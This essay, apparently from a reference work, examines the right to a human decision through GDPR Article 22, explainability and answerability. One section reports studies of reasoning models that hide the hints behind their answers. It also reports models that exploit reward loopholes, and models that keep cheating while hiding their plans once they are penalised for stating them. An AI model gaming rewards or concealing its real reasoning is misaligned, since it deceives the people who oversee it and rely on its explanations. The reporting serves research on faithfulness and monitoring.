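# The right to a human decision: when people are owed an opt-out from automated decisions, an appeal to a human, or a ban on AI deciding

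## What a right to a human decision is

A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person, rather than a computer system, decide one's case. Lawmakers have written limited versions of it into data protection law since the 1970s. Philosophers and human rights lawyers took it up later, as AI began to look like a possible substitute for officials, bankers and judges. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas said their interest came later because AI is the first technology with a real prospect of replacing human decision-makers in many domains.

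How much is lost when a program decides instead of a person depends on the case. A camera records a car in a parking bay, and a program checks the number plate against the payment records and issues a fine. A woman whose illness comes and goes applies for a disability benefit, and a program reads her form and her doctor's letters and sets the award. A court convicts a man of robbery, and a program sets his prison term. Suppose the program gets all three right: nobody had paid for the bay, the award is what the rules provide, and the term is one that a good judge could have imposed. Few drivers would think anything was missing from the parking decision. It is harder to say whether anything is missing from the benefit decision. Many people, as Tasioulas observes, viscerally reject the idea of a machine setting a prison sentence, and he asks whether that reaction is justified.

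An *automated decision* is a decision about a person in which a machine determines the outcome and no human judges the case. In *decision support*, a machine produces a score, draft or recommendation, which a human is supposed to weigh before deciding. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, here the driver, the claimant and the convicted man. If a benefits officer reads the program's draft, calls the claimant's doctor and changes the award, the program has supported a human decision. If the officer approves four hundred drafts a day without opening the files, it is much less clear who decided. *The right to human decision*, an analysis of proposals for such a right, lists this unclear boundary among the practical problems lawmakers have to solve first, and predicts that hybrids of human and machine will blur it further.

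### Prohibition, opt-out and appeal

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) gives the fullest recent statement of the right. The paper defends an Aristotelian approach to AI, in which machines should serve as tools for human flourishing. Its last proposal is a new human right, which covers decisions that significantly affect other people's rights, duties or basic interests, such as those about hiring, sentencing, loans, welfare benefits, university places and priority for medical treatment.

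Ober and Tasioulas hold that, for some decisions in this class, AI should not decide at all (a *prohibition*). Where AI may decide, they hold that the people subject to it should have the power either to choose a human decision-maker instead (an *opt-out*) or to take the AI's decision to a human afterwards (a *right of appeal to a human*).

Prohibitions, opt-outs and appeals differ in when they take effect and who has to act. A prohibition applies before a case arises, and nobody needs to invoke it. If a court may not let a program decide sentences, for example, a convicted man cannot waive the rule, even if he expects the program to be more lenient than the judge. An opt-out applies after an agency has automated a kind of decision but before it has decided a particular claim, and only if the claimant asks. An appeal comes after the machine has decided, and again the person affected has to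 ask. Someone who never opens the agency's letters therefore gets a human decision under a prohibition but a machine's decision under the other two, which matters a good deal if the people affected are ill.

Tasioulas holds that the right is primarily a right to have a human make the decision, not a right to appeal from an AI-based one. He said this in correcting an interviewer who had taken it to be a right of review, like asking to speak to a shop's manager. He linked the right to the work of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued that people should keep certain decisions away from computers altogether. This view is in slight tension with the 2024 paper, where an appeal is one of the ways to honour the right. Perhaps the appeal is best understood as a fallback for cases in which the claim to a human decision is real but too weak to rule out an automated decision at the start.

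### Output reasons and process reasons

The interviewer had also raised the worry that the human who reviews a machine's decision may have less data than the machine, and may be more easily swayed by someone's skin colour or how attractive their face is. Tasioulas conceded that human decisions could turn out worse, though he thought this was speculative and dependent on the legal system and the AI system. His main reply was that outcomes are not all that matter.

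There are two kinds of reason to prefer one decision-maker over another. *Output reasons* concern how good the decisions are, including how accurate, consistent and quick they are. *Process reasons* concern how someone reaches them. For example, if a program for matching life partners had an excellent record, with couples who stayed together longer and reported more happiness than those who found each other unaided, many people might take its suggestions, but very few would let it choose for them. Some of their reluctance would remain however much the program's record improved, because part of what they value in the relationship is having chosen each other.

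The example is limited because in love the person who chooses also lives with the choice, whereas a benefit claimant was never going to decide her own claim. Tasioulas's example of trial by jury is closer to the claimant's situation. He says people support it even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts, because they value being tried by their peers. He says the same of democracy, which people value even if a benevolent dictator would govern better.

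The distinction matters because the case for automation is serious and largely about outputs. Ober and Tasioulas set it out for courts, citing an OECD estimate that the rule of law protects 46% of the world's people, and backlogs of about 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Machine judges could be faster and cheaper than human ones, would not get tired, and might treat similar cases more consistently. Someone who has waited six years for a hearing may care more about getting a decision than about the intrinsic value of human judgment.

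Some of the replies are also about outcomes. The data used to train the system may be biased. Judges who stop deciding cases may lose the skill, and with it the ability to check the machines, and the public may come to feel that the law is something done to them. Ober and Tasioulas accept that these replies depend largely on the quality of the machines, which may improve markedly. A right based on them alone could lapse with the next good system. They therefore rely mainly on process, and name explainability, answerability (which they call accountability) and solidarity as three values that a machine judge would struggle to realise.

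The jury analogy shows that people can reasonably prefer a process to a somewhat better result, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has a right to the process. Many countries try serious crimes without juries, and few people think that this alone violates the human rights of the accused. Even if a way of deciding has value, it takes a further argument to show that deciding someone's case in any other way wrongs them, and not everyone thinks there is such an argument. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, for instance, would rather give people a claim to a well-calibrated machine decision.

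### How the idea entered the law

*From digital rights to international human rights*, by the international law professor Yuval Shany, traces the legal idea of a right to a human decision to a French law of 1978 on data processing, data files and individual liberties. That law barred decision-makers from relying solely on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a version of the rule to all member states as an individual right to opt out of automated decisions with legal or other significant effects. In 2016 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive, and the rule became Article 22 of the GDPR.

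The Council of Europe, a body separate from the EU with a larger membership, added a version of the right to its data protection convention in 2018. The new text, known as Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision that rests solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This protection is weaker than it may look, because an institution could satisfy the wording by hearing the person out and then letting the machine's result stand. When Shany wrote in December 2023, Convention 108+ had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The African Union's 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data, which contains a similar right, had entered into force in June 2023 with 15 states. China's 2021 data protection law lets people demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by a machine alone,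 if it significantly affects their rights and interests.

*The right to human decision* adds Canada, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay to the list of endorsements, and estimates that the endorsing governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. There is less agreement than this suggests. The American endorsement was the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of guidelines the government has since abandoned. The laws all reflect unease about leaving people alone with a machine's decision, but as Shany points out, they differ in which decisions they cover, how much a human has to do, and whether the person gets a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

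### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 is the most influential of these texts, and its four short paragraphs contain traces of all three forms of the right.

Under the rule in paragraph 1, people have a right not to be subjected to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" excludes decisions that a person makes with automated support, and the requirement of significant effects excludes trivial decisions, such as which advertisement someone sees.

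Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, an institution may automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 sets minimum safeguards for decisions under the contract and consent exceptions. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In effect, the person can appeal to a human when one of these exceptions permits an automated decision. Paragraph 4 tightens the exceptions for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. Institutions may base automated decisions on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and then only with safeguards.

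Paragraph 3 leaves out decisions that a law authorises, which are the ones governments typically make. If a bank relies on the contract exception to refuse a customer a loan by machine, she can insist on human intervention. A disability claimant whose government has legislated for automated awards depends on whatever "suitable measures" the legislation contains. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as a safeguard in every case, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is. Article 22 does not protect the convicted man, because the GDPR does not cover the work of criminal justice authorities. A separate 2016 EU directive does, and it forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a law permits them and provides at least for human intervention.

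Lawyers long disagreed over whether paragraph 1 is an opt-out, which lets an institution automate decisions until somebody objects, or a prohibition with exceptions, which an institution can breach even if nobody complains. Shany describes it as an opt-out. The EU's Court of Justice held that it is a prohibition in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the text through a "digital omnibus", a single bill that would amend several of the EU's digital laws. The bill would have replaced Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which institutions may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights campaigners, objected that this moved the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The bill would also have loosened the contract exception,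 so that a company could call an automated decision necessary even where a human could have made it. Under the present wording, a bank customer can argue that automation isn't necessary for her loan because a loan officer could make the decision.

The change has not become law, so the 2016 wording remains in force. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, worked from the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that draft removed the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the position's main points, including the definition of personal data, AI training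 and cookies, and mentions no change to automated decision-making. This suggests that the amendment stayed out, but it is weak evidence because a news report could omit such a detail from a long legal text. The European Parliament must still adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in Parliament had paused after a split in the largest party group. The Commission's version could therefore still be adopted.

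### A moral, legal and human right

Article 22 creates a legal right, which a legislature can take away. Ober and Tasioulas argue that every human being has a moral right that does not depend on any legislature. In their view, this moral right is a reason to write a matching right into international human rights law.

Shany explains that a legal right must meet further conditions to count as a human right in that body of law. It must belong to everyone, whatever their status or conduct, and nobody can forfeit it. It must also put duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. By contrast, the rights of consumers and "data subjects" extend only as far as the particular statutes that grant them.

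Shany thinks the right to a human decision is well on its way to crossing this line. He finds that new human rights tend to win recognition through three kinds of justification: moral claims, an analysis of the problem that weighs costs against benefits, and broad political support. The legislative record contains the moral claims that automated decisions can be arbitrary, that nobody answers for them, that the people affected take no part in them, and that a machine replaces the person with what he calls a data shadow. It also contains analysis of the problem, in warnings about how fast the technology is spreading. Political support is the weakest of the three, because lawmakers tend not to claim that other nations agree with them. Shany's confidence depends on his expectation that this will change as more countries legislate.

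Shany's reason for adding a right to a human decision is that it is hard to derive from existing rights to privacy, equality and a fair trial. In a later paper, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) separates the complaints people have about machine decisions. Existing rights partly address the flaws of inaccuracy, opacity and discrimination. But people can also object that machines cannot feel empathy or relate to them as more than a collection of data points. He tentatively suggests that a demand not to be subject to machine decisions at all touches on human dignity, and could justify a norm against any automated authority in some areas. He also notes that many human rights lawyers dislike adding rights, for fear of "rights inflation", and that people may sometimes have a rights claim to the better medical care or quicker benefit payments that AI could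 deliver.

Ober and Tasioulas call the right qualified, and nobody in this debate claims it is absolute. It is qualified in two ways. First, it covers only some decisions. Ober and Tasioulas decline to list them, saying that democratic publics should work that out with expert help and that different cultures may legitimately draw the line in different places. They don't argue for keeping AI judges out of every case. Second, even when the right applies to a decision, other considerations can override it. Shany says that most human rights permit restrictions that protect other people's rights or important public interests.

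Human rights law has a standard test for such restrictions. The state must act under a clear and accessible law (legality) and have a legitimate aim. The restriction must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well, and the gain must be worth the loss to the people whose right the state restricts (proportionality). Suppose a government wants machines alone to decide disability claims because claimants are waiting a year for an answer. It can pass a statute, and paying people sooner is plainly a legitimate aim. To show necessity, it would have to establish that it could not clear the backlog by hiring staff, by giving officers a machine's draft to correct, or by automating only the awards and leaving every refusal to a human. If none of those would work, it would still have to weigh what a claimant loses when no human has looked at her case against the harm of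 a year without money.

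## Why explainability can require a human decision-maker

A claimant denied disability benefit by a machine will probably want to know why. Ober and Tasioulas list explainability among the values that would be hard to realise with a machine judge. By this they mean that the person affected can get reasons that both justify the decision and actually produced it. Computer scientists use the word more loosely, for any technique that makes a model's workings easier to follow.

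Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, a 2023 chapter about replacing judges with AI, starts from a thin sense of the rule of law, which favours AI. In this sense, the rule of law is a set of formal demands, including that laws be general, public, clear and stable, and that officials decide cases in line with them. Tasioulas doubts that deciding in line with the law is enough, though a consistent program looks well suited to doing so.

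In his view the rule of law matters mainly because it respects *rational autonomy*, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against doing something, and act on the result. People who know the rules can plan around them, and their planning is wasted if officials then decide on some other basis. From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Law and official authority address people who can reason about what to do.
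2. An official who decides someone's case respects that capacity by giving her reasons that justify the decision and that actually led to it.
3. Some machines cannot give such reasons.
4. So some decisions need a human decision-maker.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the premises leave out and that aren't obviously true. The first is that human officials can do what the machine can't, and the second is that no other machine could do it.

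Tasioulas illustrates the second premise with a passage from Plato's *Laws*. Plato describes slave doctors, who work by trial and error and prescribe without explanation, and free doctors, who discuss the illness with the patient and don't treat him until he agrees. Tasioulas suggests that the slave doctor's method resembles machine learning.

A modern patient might still choose the slave doctor if trials showed that his cures worked better. Discussing this kind of case in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says he thinks people can tolerate unexplained treatments because researchers can measure whether they work, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. These conditions are much less likely to hold for a disability claim. There may be no agreed measure of the right award, and an agency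 under pressure to save money has somewhat different aims from the claimant.

### Tasioulas's four tests

Tasioulas sets four requirements for explaining a decision. An explanation must exist, the person subject to the decision must be able to understand it, it must justify the decision, and the reasons it gives must be the ones that actually led to the decision. He mainly has in mind deep learning, a kind of machine learning that trains large networks of simple units on a lot of data. Suppose a deep learning program has refused the claimant whose illness comes and goes.

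An explanation may exist but be withheld from the claimant, because the company that built the program treats it as a trade secret or because the agency fears that claimants would use it to game the system. In other cases there may be no adequate explanation, because even the builders cannot tell why the network gives its answers. Tasioulas cites the legal scholar Emily Berman's observation that more powerful algorithms tend to be more opaque, so an agency may have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation.

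If the agency has an explanation, the claimant must also be able to understand it. A file listing the network's millions of numerical weights would be complete and accurate but useless to her. Tasioulas says that knowing an explanation exists is no real comfort to someone who has no idea what it is.

An explanation that the claimant understands may still fail to justify the decision. Tasioulas's example is an image classifier that researchers deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. The snow explains why the classifier answered "wolf", but it is no reason to think the animal is a wolf. His legal example is Lex Machina, a system that reportedly predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data about past cases such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. Its predictions may be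 excellent, but nobody could justify a judgment by citing the loser's choice of law firm. In the claimant's case, the program may have learned that claims with letters from her doctor's practice usually fail. The agency could tell her this clearly and truthfully, but it has no bearing on what she can do on an ordinary day and how often she can do it, which is what the agency must assess under the benefit rules.

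Finally, the stated reasons must have produced the decision. Suppose the agency adds a second program that writes letters, and the letter tells the claimant that she can cook a meal on most days. This is the right kind of reason, and it may be true. But if the refusal came from the pattern about her doctor's practice, the letter is what Tasioulas calls a rationalisation, with no causal role in the result. She may spend a month collecting evidence that she cannot cook on most days, and it won't change the answer, because cooking played no part in the decision. Even if the refusal was correct, it was correct by luck, and the next claimant from the same practice may be wrongly refused.

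The parking program passes all four tests. The camera recorded the car, the records show no payment, the rule imposes a fine for that, and those facts produced the fine. Older rule-based software could also pass them for any decision whose rules someone can write out in full. So under this argument, the driver isn't owed a human decision-maker, and the claimant is owed one only if the machines that could handle her claim fail a test that a human official would pass.

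### Who can demand an explanation

Tasioulas's argument is about courts, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies the duty to explain to any institution, public or private, that has power over people and that they cannot avoid. In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), she bases this duty on people's interest in being able to influence the rules, plan how to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She calls this interest *informed self-advocacy*. It supports a right only if explanations are necessary to protect it and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

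She requires institutions to describe their rules at a high level, say why the rules are appropriate, and tell people what generally leads to a good result. Because of the limit on cost, she does not require a full account of each decision. Institutions must also provide free experts to help people use what they are told. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility, claimants were refused in notices that cited "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

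Unlike Tasioulas, Vredenburgh thinks that accountability doesn't usually require knowing the motives behind a particular decision. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it assigned income to seasonal workers for weeks when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that the demands they received were wrong without learning how the program had handled their own files.

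That is a good point against asking for too much, but it worked because the program actually applied the published rule. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them. Her view therefore still requires the stated reasons to be the real ones, though for the system as a whole rather than for each case.

Lazar thinks institutions owe explanations mainly to the whole political community and only partly to the person the decision is about. In his view, those who hold power over others must have proper authority and follow proper procedures, and they fail to meet these requirements if nobody can check whether they do. He imagines a town that picks a thousand litter wardens by a secret random process and keeps no record. When a warden orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by cannot tell the warden from an impostor, so Lazar thinks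 the town has failed to give the wardens any authority.

Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. He also wants an audit trail back to the people who authorised the decision. Showing that a decision was good is not enough, because that does not show how the institution reached it or whether the institution had the right to make it.

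An agency could largely satisfy Lazar's account by opening its program to a parliamentary committee, even if the claimant herself got very little. Vredenburgh's right would give her the rules and an adviser. It would also rule out opaque procedures when the stakes are high, the institution is distributing harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. Neither account requires a human to decide, and Lazar says existing technology could provide the explanations he wants.

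Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Cordasco and Véliz object to Vredenburgh's basing the right on self-advocacy. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is reliable and they can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that meeting those two demands makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go, so self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right. They allow that legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation. Their objection seems stronger for hiring than for disability benefits, where a statute already sets the criteria.

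### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it gave her, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court hearing the case pointed out that a right of access would be useless if firms could give untrue answers, and it asked the EU's judges what information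 the firm had to give her.

The Court of Justice answered that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a firm can't meet the duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the computation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that the firm might, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A firm that relies on one must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's.

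Three of Tasioulas's four tests have rough counterparts in this ruling. A firm cannot withhold an explanation on grounds of secrecy alone, the person must be able to understand the explanation, and it must describe what the firm actually did. The ruling has no counterpart to the fourth test, which requires the decision to be justified. A lender might satisfy the duty to explain by telling a customer, truthfully and clearly, that her score was low because of her street, although other law might forbid using her address this way. The court requires an explanation because people need one to contest the decision, and this customer would at least know what to contest.

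The EU's AI Act contains a second duty, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, because the decision need only be based on the system's output. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

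The wording allows a vague reply, such as a letter saying that the agency used a scoring tool and that the score was low. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But a machine that gave perfect explanations would satisfy both laws, and neither duty entitles anyone to a human decision-maker.

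### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

The American law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas takes as his main opponent, would drop the demand that an AI judge's stated reasons be the ones that produced its decision. He asks only that the judge give reasons supporting its result, and he thinks its opinions are sufficient if they persuade expert readers that the law supports the outcome.

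This point has some merit. Lawyers challenge a judgment by attacking its stated reasoning, and they rarely succeed by speculating about what the judge was really thinking. Similarly, a proof is no weaker because the mathematician first thought of the theorem in a dream.

Legal reasons, unlike a proof, often don't settle the matter. A competent writer could use the same file on an illness that comes and goes to write a persuasive letter granting the benefit and an equally persuasive one refusing it. If the program picks the outcome on some other ground and then writes a letter to match, the quality of the letter shows only that the outcome was defensible, not that the agency will treat the next person with the same symptoms the same way. Volokh's standard works best where the law allows only one answer, which is where an explanation is least needed.

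A stronger reply from defenders of machines, including Huq, is that human judges are no better. Judges' minds are also something of a black box, and their opinions may rationalise conclusions they reached some other way. The general suspicion has experimental support. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs before asking the person to explain the choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the rest, they fluently explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Choosing a face is very different from deciding a case with written evidence and weeks to think, but the study shows that sincere and fluent reasons can be false.

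Tasioulas replies that how far judges fall short needs to be investigated, that a shared human nature helps people interpret one another, and that human judging at least makes real explanation possible, which gives people something to hope for. The appeal to hope looks weak, because a claimant who gets a stock paragraph from an officer with ten minutes per file still has no explanation, and knowing that a better officer might have given her one is little consolation.

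Lazar argues, more convincingly, that an institution can explain a human decision without access to anyone's private motives. It can show what procedure the official followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they recorded, and whether similar cases had the same outcome. This answers the psychologists' objection to human explanations, but a well-documented machine could also supply this information. The comparison therefore depends on how well the reasons given for human and machine decisions match how those decisions are actually made, and there is now some evidence on this for machines.

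### Experiments on written reasoning

Tasioulas first gave his argument as a lecture in 2021, when it was reasonable to doubt that a machine could write a decent legal justification. Language models can now fluently write the claimant an explanation that she can follow and that cites the right rules. It is still unclear whether that explanation describes what determined the answer.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This is a useful record of the decision if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where the hint switched the answer,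 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where a loophole rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the loophole almost always, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A benefits file contains many possible hints. For example, an assessor's remark that the claimant "seemed fine" might change the result without appearing in the decision letter. However, the researchers planted their hints, and an omission isn't always deceptive, since a model may leave out something that made only a small difference.

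Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. A model that answers yes both times has contradicted itself, and it may have written a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In the hint experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention the hint 75% of the time. The two figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Reversed questions expose only unfaithfulness that ends in a contradiction, while the hint experiment also caught unstated influences on consistent answers, and a refused claimant has reason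 to worry about both.

All of these models are old, and newer ones may do better, but this seems to depend on how companies train them. At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model largely stopped revealing such plans but kept cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a similar effect from a training run that accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written reasoning.

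A public agency would face pressure to make much the same mistake. Its lawyers want letters that survive an appeal, and a letter that mentions the doctor's practice won't. If the agency trains its system on which letters the lawyers approve, the system may well stop mentioning the practice but keep using it to make decisions. This is an extrapolation, because both companies' results concern a model's reasoning rather than its letters. But the results suggest that a good-looking explanation is weak evidence of a good decision, and even weaker evidence if the system was trained to produce such explanations.

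None of these experiments shows that faithful machine explanations are impossible. They also lack a human baseline, because nobody has given benefits officers the same test.

### If machine explanations become faithful

Engineers may well solve this problem, and machines are already easier to test than people in one respect. An agency can run the claimant's file through the machine again with a letter from a different practice, or without the assessor's aside, and see whether the answer changes. It cannot do that with an officer, who will remember the file. If an agency ran such checks routinely, its machine's stated reasons might become more trustworthy than its staff's, and explainability would count in favour of the machine.

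An explanation can accurately describe how a decision was made without justifying it. For example, an accurate explanation of the wolf classifier's output could be that it relied on snow. Even with faithful explanations, then, decisions would still need reasons that justify them, and the duties that Lazar and Vredenburgh describe would still apply. These requirements would exclude opaque or careless officials as well as opaque or badly designed machines.

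The philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts that a machine could ever fully meet the demand for explanation. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), she points out that learning which factor made a difference is often not enough. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long loan history, she may want to know why loan history counts. A long history might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with wealth. Taylor thinks that people who ask this want the kind of reasons that agents have, and that asking an automated system for them is like asking a cloud why it rained. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, though she admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes explanations were meant to serve.

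Even if Taylor is right about machines, it doesn't follow that a human must decide each case. The people who chose loan history as a criterion presumably had reasons, and the bank can be required to give them. Officials could likewise defend the rules for disability benefits, while a faithful machine showed the claimant how those rules had settled her claim. She would then have everything she needs to understand, check and contest the refusal.

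Tasioulas accepts that the case for human judges might have to be made without relying on explainability. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a machine's decision matches the law and that the legal justification really produced it. He thinks something would still be missing, because the machine has not committed itself to the decision and cannot take responsibility for it.

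## Why answerability can require a human decision-maker

Suppose a program refuses the claimant's disability benefit and gets everything right. The letter gives, in plain words, the rule she failed to meet and the evidence for that. The reasons are good, and they actually determined the result. She asks at the agency's office who decided to refuse her. The man at the desk tells her that the system did and he cannot change the result. The manager who bought the system has never heard of her, and neither have the engineers who built it. If she showed them all the file, they might agree that the refusal was correct, but none of them ever judged that the agency should refuse her.

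This refusal lacks *answerability*. A decision-maker is answerable for a decision if they have committed themselves to it and others can call on them to defend it. An answerable officer might be mistaken, tired or rude, but if the claimant told him that he had misread her doctor's letter, he would have to stand by the refusal or admit that he was wrong. She can have the program run again with corrected data, which may help her more, but the refusal was still nobody's judgment.

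The word "responsibility" also has several other meanings. Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from moral responsibility, which requires that a person be related to her actions in a way that makes it proper to hold her accountable for them. A storm can be causally responsible for a late benefit payment, just as the program is for the refusal, but a storm cannot give reasons for the delay.

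Liability is exposure to a penalty or a bill. In *Answering for Crime*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff (2007) distinguishes it from responsibility, which he understands as being answerable to those who have the standing to demand an explanation. A surgeon whose patient dies should explain to the family what she did and why, even if she did nothing wrong and owes them no money. An insurer has to pay for a crash but doesn't have to justify the driving, because it wasn't the driver.

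Accountability is broader than answerability and usually applies to institutions. Auditors, regulators, courts and voters can inspect what an agency does and penalise it. An agency may be fully accountable for its error rate even though nobody in it can defend a particular refusal as their own judgment.

### What a judge commits to

Tasioulas argues that the rule of law depends on the rational autonomy of officials as well as that of the people they govern. A human judge commits to following the law as a set of standards that give both her and the litigants reasons to act. She also commits to making her decisions match the law, as a general practice and in each case. Finally, she commits to one result in the case before her as the one that accords with the law.

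In making these commitments she exercises her rational autonomy, since she could have resigned rather than apply the law, or chosen a different sentence. Because she chose, the convicted man and the public in whose name she acts can ask her to answer for the seven years she gave him. A program might also produce a seven-year sentence for the same legal reasons, but Tasioulas thinks it cannot make commitments, because it cannot consider whether to follow the law at all.

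Tasioulas holds that being judged by someone answerable has value in itself. His main evidence is that people value it even when they think the decision was wrong. A litigant who has lost may still be glad that a judge worked through the law and took responsibility for the result. People also want their "day in court" when they have little hope of winning. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would prefer an algorithm herself but reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

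This evidence is weak. An offender may want a human judge because humans sometimes show mercy. People who want a day in court may only want to be heard, and an agency could arrange that by having an officer listen to the claimant and enter what she says into the program. The case of the correct and fully explained refusal is a better test, because it holds the result and the explanation fixed. But people have to judge by intuition whether that refusal lacks anything, and their intuitions probably differ.

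Volokh's view implies that nothing is missing, because he values a judge's oath, integrity and sense of responsibility only as means to fair, sound and efficiently produced results. He could also explain the loser's attitude as a habit. People know from experience that officials who have to defend a decision usually take more care over it, so they may still want someone answerable even where that no longer improves the result.

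I don't think habit can be the whole explanation, because people care about answerability even when they don't doubt the result. If the owner of a small firm has to lay off one person and lets a program choose, the employee of twenty years who loses her job may accept that the choice was right and still feel that the owner owed it to her to decide personally. This suggests that answerability has some value of its own, but it doesn't show how much, and Tasioulas leaves open how far better results could outweigh it.

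### Bearing the moral weight

The employee's complaint depends on what the owner already owed her. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka bases her case for human decisions on obligations of this kind. She argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions human experts would.

Susienka takes the term *recognition respect* from a 1977 paper by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means the respect people are owed because they are human moral agents, as opposed to the esteem they earn by doing things well. In her view, this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of a high-stakes decision. A person has to endorse the judgment for this particular individual, aware of what it will mean for that individual's life, and an official who merely reports a machine's output does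 not do this.

Susienka asks for more than Tasioulas does. A judge could commit herself to a seven-year sentence and defend it ably while feeling nothing, but Susienka thinks such decisions "ought not leave us cold". It is hard to see how a right could include this feeling. A court can check whether an officer read the file but not whether it weighed on him, and an officer who decides forty claims a week probably protects himself by not letting them affect him.

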